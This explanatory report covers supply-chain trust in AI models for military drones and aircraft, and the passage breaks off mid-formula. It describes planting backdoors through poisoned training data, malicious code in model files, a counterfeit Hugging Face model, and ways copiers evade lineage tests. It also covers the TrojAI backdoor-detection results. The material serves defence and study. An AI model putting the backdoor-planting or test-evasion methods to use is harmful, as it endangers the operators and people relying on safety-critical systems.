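# Trust in the supply chain of AI models for defence and safety-critical systems

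## How a model reaches a weapon or a cockpit, and what there is to verify

Trust in the supply chain of AI models is a question of whether an organisation can depend on a model that other people built and that it cannot fully inspect. Armed forces face this question when they buy drones, intelligence software or weapons with machine-learning components. The makers and operators of aircraft, power plants and other systems whose failure can kill face it too. Many of these organisations download a model or buy a product that contains one instead of training their own, and several companies may have worked on the model before it arrives.

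Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries divides this supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Infrastructure and hardware carry mostly the same risks as in any other computer system, but the data and the model present new difficulties because of how a model is made.

Within a larger system, a machine-learning component is a part whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by programmers. A component that finds vehicles in photographs, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel, multiplies and adds the values through many layers, and outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a score. The multipliers, called weights, determine what the model does, and training sets their values. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs a labelled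 photograph through the layers, measures the error L between the output and the correct label, and changes every weight w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size and the derivative shows which way the error grows. Developers repeat this over many examples, then save the weights to a file.

Computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of these numbers and language models billions, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams. (The department has also been called the Department of War since September 2025.) As a rule, nobody can explain what one of these numbers stands for, whereas an analyst can usually explain a coefficient in an ordinary statistical model.

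Suppliers provide models in different ways. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its supplier or a cloud company, and users reach it over a network without ever holding the weights. Other arrangements fall in between, such as a supplier delivering weights to a single customer under licence.

### From public photographs to a drone

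In this invented example, an army wants a small surveillance drone to pick out vehicles in its video and mark them on an operator's screen. Each step in the example is ordinary practice.

The supply chain for the drone's model begins with a dataset made by people who have never heard of the drone. A university group collects a few million photographs from the web, pays workers to draw boxes round the objects and label them, and publishes the collection. Anyone who downloads it gets the images and labels but cannot see who first uploaded each photograph or whether somebody altered it beforehand. The downloader can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the published one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that this check only compares the copy with the source, so it cannot detect changes made to the data before publication.

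A technology company then uses this collection and others, some of them private, to train a base model, a general vision model that others adapt for their own products. The company publishes the model's weights, which are a file of numbers, with a model card, a short document on the model's purpose and known weaknesses. The next firm in line receives both but cannot see the training run, including which images the company used, which it threw out, and who had access to the machines.

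That next firm specialises in aerial imagery. It fine-tunes the base model, or trains it further for a specific task, on perhaps 40,000 overhead pictures of cars, lorries and armoured vehicles. The arithmetic is the same as before, but it starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, which is why so small a dataset can be enough and why flaws in the base model can carry over. Some of the pictures come from the government and some from a commercial seller. The firm also generates synthetic ones by computer, because photographs of the rarer vehicles are scarce. It passes on a new weights file and a sheet of test scores, but whether it passes on the pictures depends on the contract. The Department of Defense warns that traditional data rights may not give the government access to training data or details of the model, and that firms may be especially reluctant to share synthetic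 data, which makes testing longer and more extensive.

The fine-tuned model is too large for the drone's processor, so a fourth company compresses it, often by storing each weight with fewer digits. The company also converts the file to the format the chip requires and bundles it with code that loads the model and prepares the camera images. Rounding the weights can change the model's outputs, so the earlier test scores may not apply to the packaged version, and the contractor who receives it cannot tell how much the outputs have changed without testing again. Packaging also creates an opportunity for a conventional software attack, in which an attacker adds malicious code to a saved model file so that the code runs when someone loads the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which such files kept reaching popular sharing platforms without security checks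 flagging them.

The prime contractor, the company that sells the finished drone, installs the package. Its engineers connect the camera, choose the score above which a box appears on the screen, and write the software that acts on the result. Raising that score removes false boxes that could overwhelm the operator, but it also leaves more real vehicles unmarked. The army receives a drone, a manual and a test report, and has a contract with only one of the five organisations whose work contributes to each box on the screen.

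The model may perform differently inside the drone than it did on the specialist firm's test pictures. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) make the same point about aircraft in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the US aviation regulator (DAL A is the strictest of aviation's assurance levels). They say that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical use, because the hazards arise from its interactions with other components and with the surroundings.

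The last stage is updating the model. When the army moves the drone from northern Europe to a desert, the detection rate falls. The contractor collects new footage, has the specialist firm retrain the model, and sends out the new weights. The army receives a version number and a better score on desert images, but no list of what else changed, and probably nobody could write one. The Department of Defense says that every retraining on new data alters performance, and that it is not generally possible to predict in what way or by how much.

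The software company Domino and four partner firms already develop, deploy and retrain models for the US Navy's unmanned underwater vehicles, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The work began with mine hunting. A later deal, worth up to $100 million, is meant to get new detection models to the vehicles in days. In Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*, Domino's chief executive gave the example of drones trained to detect Russian mines in the Baltic that the Navy then needed in the Strait of Hormuz.

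Such fast updates conflict with the way civil aviation works. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, expects each new version of a trained model to go through safety assurance, and accepts that this limits how often a supplier can update. Both approaches are reasonable, because a mine-hunting model that is three months out of date may miss mines, while one updated three days ago has only three days of evidence behind it.

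### What someone could hide in a model

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it.

The standard example is a street-sign classifier that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built in *BadNets*. It recognised stop signs correctly unless they carried a special sticker, in which case it classified them as speed limit signs. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to the class he wants. During training, the model learns to associate the patch with that class, just as it learns to associate other visual patterns with labels.

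Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoored network could match the best available performance on the user's own training and validation samples, so a buyer who tested it in the normal way would find nothing wrong. The backdoor in their street-sign detector could also persist after someone retrained the network for another task, where the trigger cut accuracy by 25% on average. In the invented drone supply chain, the aerial-imagery firm could therefore fine-tune in good faith on clean pictures and still pass on a backdoor from upstream. Later researchers designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning, and others used everyday objects such as sunglasses as triggers in face-recognition systems. NIST calls the design of models that withstand this sort of supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, investigated whether a buyer can detect a backdoor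 in finished weights.

It is harder to say how likely such an attack is in practice. The attacker needs some control over the training process, which NIST considers difficult to get. The real incidents NIST lists involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Google's spam filter, and a malware-classification service. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent in, and the attackers sent bad material after release. None of the incidents involved a backdoor planted before delivery. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it names no case. On a fair reading, researchers have shown that the attack works, but there is no public evidence of its use against a weapon or an aircraft. A successful attack would be hard to notice, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

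### Why the usual software checks do not carry over

Engineers know how to establish confidence in conventional software that must not fail. Aviation's standard for such software, DO-178C, is based on tracing. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that no code is unnecessary and no requirement is unmet. Reviewers also read the code. Coverage testing then measures which statements and branches the tests ran. A branch that no test reached indicates a missing test or code that should not exist.

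On the drone, all of this works for a rule such as "return to base when the battery falls below 20%". An inspector can find the line of code, read it, and watch a test run it. But no single one of the model's hundred million weights carries out "detect a lorry under partial tree cover", and every one of them may contribute a little. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that the relationship between requirements and learned parameters cannot be established. According to the FAA, the problem arises because training produced the implementation and no engineer designed it, so nobody can derive its details from the requirements and justify them one by one.

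Code review does no better. The program that runs the network is fairly short and may be flawless, but a reviewer who reads it learns only that it multiplies and adds. Coverage testing also fails, because nearly every image passes through the same arithmetic. A single photograph of an empty field can exercise close to all of the code without showing whether the network can recognise a lorry.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also objects that AI systems may give different outputs for identical inputs, which defeats any test that relies on repetition. This is true of language models that pick each word partly by chance, but it does not describe the drone well. A detector with frozen weights will normally return the same boxes for the same pixels, and the FAA classes trained models of this kind as fixed and deterministic. The problem for the drone is that nearly identical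 inputs can produce different outputs.

When engineers test an aircraft, they measure it at chosen speeds and altitudes and assume that it behaves smoothly in between. They can justify this assumption from physics, and can also predict where it fails, for instance near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense observes that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where behaviour will change abruptly. A tiny change in an input image can produce a very different output, and the inputs that cause failures may be scattered throughout the operating range rather than gathered at its edges. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It tells testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately and to search actively for failures, because a conventional test plan will tend to make the system look more predictable than it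 is.

A model can also score well for the wrong reasons. If most of the military lorries in the test pictures stood on muddy tracks, a model that responds to muddy tracks will do well on the test but fail when a lorry is on tarmac. This can happen without an attacker. One of the failures that the Department of Defense discusses is a self-driving car that ran into an articulated bus in San Francisco, where such buses are common. Engineers can still use some older methods, such as tracing and reviewing the software around the model, but they can no longer justify claims about the model's behaviour by examining its internals.

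### Four questions about the same file

Anyone who has to decide whether to depend on the drone's model needs to find out four things:

- Is this the file that the supplier made?
- Does it behave as the user needs?
- Who can change it or withdraw it?
- Who answers if it fails?

Evidence on one of these often passes for evidence on another. The file's origin is a matter of provenance, the record of where a model, its data and its software came from and what people did to them. Digital signatures and AI bills of materials (structured lists of what went into a system and who supplied it) help establish provenance. But a signature would still match if the supplier had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned pictures, and a model of unclear origin might perform very well in every test the army runs.

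Control depends largely on how the supplier delivers the model. An army that runs open weights on its own machines has a copy that nobody outside can alter or recall. The supplier of a hosted model can change the terms, end the service or replace the weights, and if it replaces the weights, earlier test results may no longer apply. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to assess who owns a supplier, because control over the supplier can affect how a system performs and may change over time. Whoever can send an update to the drone can change the model it runs.

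The FAA insists that the AI is not accountable for anything. Responsibility falls on its designer and maintainer unless the law places it elsewhere. That works when the designer can be held to account. The prime contractor has obligations to the army, but the university group that published the photographs made no commitments to anyone, and the company behind the base model may have released it without a warranty. An open-weight model that no supplier can take away may therefore also have no supplier who will take responsibility for it.

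### Unverified for what?

A model is unverified if its user lacks evidence, adequate for the intended use, of where it came from, how it behaves or who can change it. The intended use is the most important part of this definition. The Department of Defense likewise grants accreditation, its official acceptance of a model, only "for a specific purpose".

Evidence that is ample for trusting a model to draft a memo is far from enough for trusting it to select a target, even if the weights are the same. An officer who asks a language model for a memo about leave arrangements knows the rules and can correct any mistakes in a few minutes. If the memo contains nothing sensitive, it hardly matters who trained the model or whether the supplier replaced it last night. But if the same model selects a target from intelligence reports, the officer cannot tell from the output alone whether the named building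 is a depot or a school. There may be little time to check, and nobody can undo the result.

The drone's model doesn't have to be very reliable if it only draws boxes on video that an operator is watching anyway. If the contractor later feeds the coordinates of those boxes to a weapon, the army needs much stronger evidence that the model works, especially in rare cases. Even a carefully chosen test set can mislead, because misidentifying one ambulance among two thousand lorries hardly changes the average score. Developers normally want test data that resembles everyday conditions, but the Department of Defense cautions that this may be counterproductive for many military uses, because the system has to work in very rare events that everyday data barely contains.

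The evidence can also go out of date. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, notes that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context as well as to model updates. When the army took its drone from northern Europe to the desert, the drone's model was unverified from the first flight there, before anyone had retrained it.

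## Signed files and bills of materials: what a provenance record proves

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026, jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NCSC NZ publishes the same text as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The agencies name the main risks in each part of the supply chain and recommend remedies.

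| Part | Main risks | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poor or biased data; poisoning; attackers extracting private data from the finished model | Keep outside data on isolated systems until it passes tests; check hashes and signatures; track changes |
| Models | Malicious code in saved files or among the weights; backdoors; inputs designed to fool the model | Use file formats that cannot run code; verify signatures; keep a register of approved versions; test before use and regularly afterwards |
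| Software | Vulnerable or counterfeit libraries | Scan for malware; keep a list of components; install security updates |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Weaknesses in the drivers and firmware of AI chips | Accept only signed drivers and firmware; separate the networks |
| Third-party services | A supplier's poor security; confusion over who is responsible for what | Assess suppliers; write audit rights and security duties into contracts |

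Much of this is ordinary computer security. The advice on saved models is more specific, and some of it is easy to follow. A file format that stores only weights, and no code, prevents malicious code from running when someone loads the model, and the agencies find that such formats rarely have significant downsides. Other measures take far more resources. An organisation can train several models on different datasets and compare their outputs to spot a poisoned one, but the agencies accept that this may be impractical for lower-risk uses. They leave each organisation to set its own priorities. The guidance is voluntary, so binding security requirements have to come from statutes and contracts.

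Two of the recommended measures, a digital signature on the model's files and an AI bill of materials, produce a provenance record that can travel with the model.

### How a publisher signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry body that develops security tools for open-source software. It points out that different teams usually train and deploy a large model, so the files have to pass between organisations. With engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, it built a tool for signing these files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out its signature format in June.

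Suppose that the company behind the drone's base model uses this tool. When the company publishes its weights, the program works through four steps:

1. It computes a hash h(f) of every file f in the release, including the weights and the configuration. The usual hash function, SHA-256, gives a number of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
2. It writes the path p and the hash of each file into a list called a manifest, M = {(p₁, h(f₁)), …, (pₙ, h(fₙ))}. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the same step.
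3. It signs the manifest with a private key k that only the publisher holds, which produces a signature s = Sign(k, M).
4. It saves M and s in a separate file and leaves the model's own files as they were.

The aerial-imagery firm downloads the model together with the signature file. Its copy of the program uses the publisher's public key to confirm that s belongs to M, then hashes every downloaded file again and compares the results with the manifest. IBM, which signs some of its models, tells users to make sure, before verifying, that they have not added, removed or modified any file. A file can also change after the download, so the check is most useful immediately before a program loads the model. The drone's software could repeat it at every start and refuse to load a file that fails.

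The firm has to get the public key from a source it trusts. Large organisations often run their own certificate systems, and the OpenSSF format works with them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative for publishers who do not want to guard a key for years. The person or training system signing the model proves its identity to Sigstore, for instance through an existing email account, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which others can inspect. The log entry lets users check the signature long after the certificate has expired. The company can also watch the log for signatures it did not expect, and so catch a dishonest employee who signs a model in its name. An army that does not want to announce each new detection model in a public log can run a private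 version of the service.

Anyone can sign a file, including an attacker, so the person checking it has to specify whose signature they expect. IBM, for example, gives its users the exact email address to enter. A program that reports "valid signature" without comparing the signer's name with the expected one proves very little.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the model behaves well, so a correctly signed model can still contain a backdoor. Users of a hosted model cannot check even the signature themselves, because they never receive any files to hash.

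### What fine-tuning does to the signature

The drone's model passes through five organisations, and most of them change it. The university group publishes its photographs with a hash but no signature. The technology company signs its base model, and the aerial-imagery firm checks that signature before fine-tuning the model. The first training step changes the weights, and therefore the file's hash, so the technology company's signature no longer matches. The signature check cannot distinguish honest fine-tuning from sabotage, since both change the file.

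So the firm signs the fine-tuned model in its own name. The packaging company compresses the weights, which invalidates that signature too, and signs the result. The prime contractor installs the package and signs the complete software for the drone. The army can now verify that the software came from its contractor. But the weights on the drone match none of the earlier manifests, and the contractor's signature alone contains no record of the technology company or the photographs.

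The companies could preserve the links if each kept the signature file it received and issued a signed statement of the form "we took the model with hash A, trained it on the data with hash B, and obtained the model with hash C". The OpenSSF format has an optional section for such statements, although Maruseac and colleagues described support for it, and standard entries for training data and hardware, as still to come. However, nobody can calculate C from A and B without repeating the training, so if a company quietly added a thousand pictures from another source, its statement would look the same.

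A user can check a provenance record by repeating the training. The agencies recommend reproducible builds, in which a developer releases the components and the instructions, and the user builds the final product and compares its hash. This works well for much conventional software. For a model, the user needs the data, the code and enough computing power, and even then small differences in how chips round numbers can produce slightly different weights. Alternatively, the training machine can produce the record itself. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists several research systems that do this, some of them inside protected hardware that the operator cannot easily tamper with. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also includes provenance among its research questions.

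The agencies suggest that users prune, compress or fine-tune a model they have obtained, because altering the weights can destroy malware hidden among them. But once the drone's model is altered, it no longer matches the supplier's signature, so the user has to verify the model first, then alter it and sign the new version. Altering the weights also does not reliably remove backdoors, since the one in Gu and colleagues' street-sign detector could survive retraining.

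The other problem is old versions. Suppose the contractor withdraws version 4 of the model because it misses vehicles in the desert. Its signature remains valid, so an attacker or a careless technician could reinstall it without triggering an alarm. The register of approved versions that the agencies recommend deals with this, as long as the drone's software checks the register as well as the signature.

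### Malicious and counterfeit models

A counterfeit on Hugging Face, a website that hosts nearly three million models, shows why engineers need to check the signer's name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake version of an OpenAI model. Its uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. In under 18 hours the fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because all but ten of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two formulaic patterns. Hugging Face has removed it. Its popularity would have reassured a hurried engineer, but it would have failed a signature check that named OpenAI as the expected signer.

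How common such files appear to be depends on what researchers look for. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 newly uploaded models from three public sites and watched what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, where they had scanned 105,000, a rate of about one in 2,600. Only two of the 41 were what they call real-world malware. By August 2026 they had found 105 more, two of them real-world cases. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a separate search of 3.27 million public repositories that found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The searches used different methods, so their rates are hard to compare.

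Scanners are not reliable enough to settle the question. Four existing scanners detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of Ali and Case's 41 models. On a sample of 10,000 models, the same scanners together raised 565 alarms, of which eight were correct. Ali and Case's own system caught only five of those eight, so their count of 41 is probably too low.

HiddenLayer names NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle site as adopters of the OpenSSF format, and NVIDIA signs each version of a model separately. Signed models still need scanning, because an attacker can sign a malicious upload and a reputable publisher can be deceived. The known attackers have mostly wanted things such as passwords and cryptocurrency, and none of these cases involved a weapon or an aircraft. Stolen passwords could still put the drone at risk, because an engineer at the aerial-imagery firm who ran the counterfeit might have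 given away the login to the machine on which the firm trains and signs the army's model.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

Software companies list the components in their programs so that a customer who hears of a flaw in a library can find out which products use it. An AI bill of materials extends this list to models and datasets. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were both originally designed for software. CycloneDX records the model as a component, with a name, version, supplier and licence, and adds a machine-readable model card and links to related material. SPDX has an AI profile, which adds fields for information such as training settings, known limitations, safety risks and the use of sensitive personal data. SPDX also records relationships between entries, such as which dataset a model was trained on.

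For the drone's fine-tuned model, a short list might read as follows. The details are invented.

- **Component:** overhead vehicle detector, version 2.3, from the aerial-imagery firm, with the hash of the weights file.
- **Parent:** the technology company's base vision model, version 1.1, with its hash.
- **Training data:** 22,000 government pictures, 12,000 from a commercial seller and 6,000 synthetic ones, with a hash for each collection.
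- **Licence:** military use permitted, no redistribution.
- **Known limitations:** few examples of vehicles in snow or sand.
- **Software:** the library that loads the model, with its version number.

If the commercial seller discovers that somebody tampered with its pictures, the army can search its lists for every model trained on them. Without lists, it would have to ask each contractor, who might have to ask someone else. If the army had read the line on limitations, it might also have expected trouble in the desert. But the list contains only the supplier's statements, and a signature proves who made them, not whether they are true.

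Published models rarely come with enough information to fill in such a list. Erfan and colleagues took 97,940 models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads, and used an existing tool to generate a CycloneDX list for each from whatever its publisher had made available. The tool awards a score out of 100:

Score = P × Σ Wᵢ × (fields present in category i ÷ fields in category i)

The weights W are 30 points for the model card, 10 for links to other material and 20 for each of the remaining three categories. P is a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54.3 and the best 68.7. Even these scores are inflated, because every generated list earned 20 points for header fields such as the format's name and a serial number.

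The content of the lists was much less complete. A licence appeared in 73% of them, datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and a safety-risk assessment in 10%. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. Some other results probably reflect the tool. For example, no list had an entry for intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The study covers only public models, and a defence contractor may keep better records. However, the drone's base model is public, and a contractor cannot pass on information that the model's publisher never released.

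### The US Army's attempt to require the list

In 2023 the US Army proposed that companies selling it AI supply an AI bill of materials. This would have added many details to the usual software list, including an outline of the training data. Breaking Defense reported that Young Bang, a senior acquisition official, called the idea "critical" that August while inviting companies to comment. The companies objected that such a detailed list would expose their intellectual property. Bang replied that the Army wanted to understand the security risks and did not intend to reverse-engineer anyone's product.

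In April 2024 the Army backed down and said it would ask for a "summary card" instead of an AI bill of materials. According to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024), the card would give certain statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. Bang compared it to a baseball card and told reporters that it was less detailed and less threatening to companies.

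The companies had a point, because the choice and preparation of training data can account for much of a model's advantage over others, and a supplier has no guarantee that a document given to a government stays there. But the Army could not use a card with performance statistics to find out which of its models had learned from the commercial seller's pictures. A supplier could protect most of its secrets by listing only the hashes of its datasets. The Army could then compare them with the hash of a file it knew to be poisoned without learning anything else about the data. The comparison would fail if the supplier had edited the file before hashing it, as suppliers usually do.

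The Army's other plan was to bring outside models into an environment it controlled, retrain them there on military data and validate them. This programme, Project Linchpin, had awarded Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat contracts worth up to $2 million in total for tools to vet AI. Retraining in a secure place protects the model from that point on, but it cannot make up for missing information about earlier stages. The National Security Agency, part of the same department as the Army, has since co-signed the joint guidance, in which the agencies tell organisations to require an AI bill of materials.

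### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a supplier keeps no records or lies about them, the model itself may still contain evidence of its origin. Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models on the site. A government that excludes models from a particular country also needs a way to recognise one that has been renamed.

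A useful test should still recognise a model's descendant after fine-tuning or compression, and should not match unrelated models just because they share a design. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) calls these requirements robustness and uniqueness.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the problem into a statistical test. They start from the hypothesis that two models, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, grew from independent random starting weights. The units inside a layer of a network have no natural order, so a program can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing any output. If the models are unrelated, a shuffled copy of θ₁ should resemble θ₂ about as much as the original does. If one descends from the other, their units still line up, and shuffling ruins the resemblance. With T random shuffles π₁ to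 π_T and a measure of similarity φ, the p-value is, apart from the handling of ties,

p = (1 + number of shuffles for which φ(πₜ(θ₁), θ₂) ≥ φ(θ₁, θ₂)) ÷ (T + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles is as similar as the original, p is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version that can give far smaller p-values. Among the 210 pairs drawn from 21 models of the same design, their tests identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs in which one model had undergone long further training.

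Someone who copies a model can defeat this test by shuffling its units, which does not reduce the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first matches the units of the two models. The new test no longer gives an exact p-value, but it still worked after the units were shuffled, and it could identify which layers of a larger Llama model had been used in a smaller one.

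These methods need the weights. For a hosted model, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, found a way to work from answers alone. They send the same T random prompts to a suspected parent f and a suspected child g and measure how often both produce the same next token, or piece of a word:

μ = (1/T) × number of prompts xⱼ for which f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)

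Unrelated language models also agree fairly often, so the test compares μ, the agreement between f and g, with g's agreement with several control models. It counts g as a descendant of f only if f agrees with g significantly more than every control does. In trials with over 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The trials did not include a supplier who knows about the method and adjusts the outputs to escape it. Heavy fine-tuning can hide the connection.

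Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA makes such comparisons quick enough for routine use. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model's weights and compares them with records of known base models. In its main trial, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models and matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs, though Bin Adil and Aamir stress that the trial was small. The tool abstains in doubtful cases because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship.

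In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in the weights of a Huawei model and the same pattern in an Alibaba model. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied having derived its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Even a high score does not show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method that also infers the order, using the changes left by each round of fine-tuning, without the owner's help. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses patterns in the weights to distinguish models with a common base from those that only belong to the same series.

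No test that compares weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model copies much of the other's behaviour but none of its weights, and the two count as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition.

If its contract gives it access to the drone's packaged weights, the army could compare them with the published base model. Compression may not prevent this. modelDNA gave a heavily compressed language model a similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model, although it cannot yet read some compressed formats. All these results come from language models, so someone would have to repeat the trials on vision models before the army could rely on them. A match would tell the army which base model to examine for flaws, but the army would still have to test how its own copy behaves to find out whether those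 flaws survived.

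## TrojAI: can a buyer find a backdoor in a finished model?

A model with a valid signature and a complete bill of materials can still contain a backdoor, so a buyer who wants to rule one out has to examine the model itself. From 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid teams to develop software to detect backdoors. The programme was called TrojAI, after "trojan", IARPA's word for a backdoor. According to IARPA's *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024), the four lead contractors were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. The fullest account of the results is the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). Kristopher Reese managed the programme.

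IARPA focused on finished models because buyers rarely see the training data and cannot search it for planted examples. Reese and colleagues assume a buyer who has outsourced the training and must check the model before using it. The army with the surveillance drone is in this position if its contract gives it the weights. Reese told AFCEA, a US association for military communications specialists, that the detection work assumed access to the weights. Most of the results therefore do not apply to hosted models.

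### How NIST tested the detectors

NIST built 19,264 models for the tests over the programme and planted backdoors in about half of them, so it knew which ones had a backdoor. The earliest models classified images. Later ones judged the tone of a text, answered questions, found objects in pictures, steered agents through simple games or recognised malware. The last were language models with up to 9 billion weights, but there were only 194 of them.

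Each round covered one kind of task. NIST published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, so that teams could develop their detectors. It withheld the rest so that teams could not examine them by hand, because IARPA wanted software that worked without an expert watching. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on the withheld models on its own machines, cut off from the internet. In later rounds NIST published fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, since a real buyer will not have hundreds of examples.

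It was hard to make a fair test. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two road signs can look much like one with a backdoor. An input designed after training can also fool a clean network. NIST tried to separate these cases from backdoors by training accurate models with some resistance to such inputs, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

For each model, a detector gave a probability p that it contained a backdoor. NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. Lower is better, and a detector that always gives 0.5 scores 0.69. The target in the early rounds was 0.345. Cross-entropy heavily penalises misplaced confidence. A clean model given a 0.9 probability of being backdoored scores 2.3, and one given 0.999 scores 6.9. Teams responded by limiting how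 close to 0 or 1 their probabilities could go, which improved their scores without finding any more backdoors.

NIST later made ROC-AUC its main measure. A detector gives each model a score and flags those above a threshold. Plotting the share of backdoored models flagged against the share of clean models flagged, at every threshold, gives a curve, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Ten backdoored and ten clean models make 100 such pairs, so a detector that ranks 93 of them correctly has a ROC-AUC of 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A buyer cannot use ROC-AUC alone to choose a threshold or work out how many of the resulting alarms will be false.

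### Weight analysis

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis treats the weights as data and never runs the model:

1. Collect many models of a similar kind, some clean and some backdoored, with the answers known.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate summary figures such as the largest and smallest weight, the average, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
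3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these figures.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

A backdoor can leave a trace in a model's weights. In an image classifier, the last layer has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the model classify any picture as a "speed limit" sign, that class has to accept pictures of almost anything, and positive weights accumulate in its row. A team at the University of California San Diego added up the weights in each row and applied a standard statistical test for a single outlier among the sums.

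The arbitrary order of the units in a layer makes it harder to find backdoors by comparing weights, just as it makes it harder to test whether one model descends from another. One team sorted the weights in each layer before comparing them. For networks that had started from random weights, this raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small models that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of road-sign classifiers. Where all the models had started from the same base, their units already lined up and sorting removed useful information. For one design, ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

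When models share a base, it usually helps to subtract the base model's weights and examine the difference. The army could do this for its drone if the bill of materials named the base model correctly. It would also have to deal with the packaging company's compression. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can alter weights in ways that look like a backdoor or hide one.

Weight analysis is fast. One version took about ten minutes to check all the test models in a malware round, though it needed 34 hours for a round of object detectors. It also needs no images or text as input for the model. However, the buyer must have a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, and the result is only a probability, with no evidence of what the backdoor does. The method also tends to get worse as models grow, because adding a backdoor noticeably changes a small network that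 needs all its weights for its task, while in a large network with spare capacity the change can be spread thinly across the weights.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find the input that would set off a backdoor. It adjusts the input images while keeping the weights learned in training fixed.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether some patch makes an image classifier f answer "lorry" whatever the picture shows. The program takes a few clean pictures x₁ to xₙ and covers part of each with a patch. A mask m determines where the patch lies and how opaque it is, and p is its pattern, so the altered picture is x′ᵢ = (1 − m)xᵢ + mp. The program then adjusts m and p in small steps to minimise

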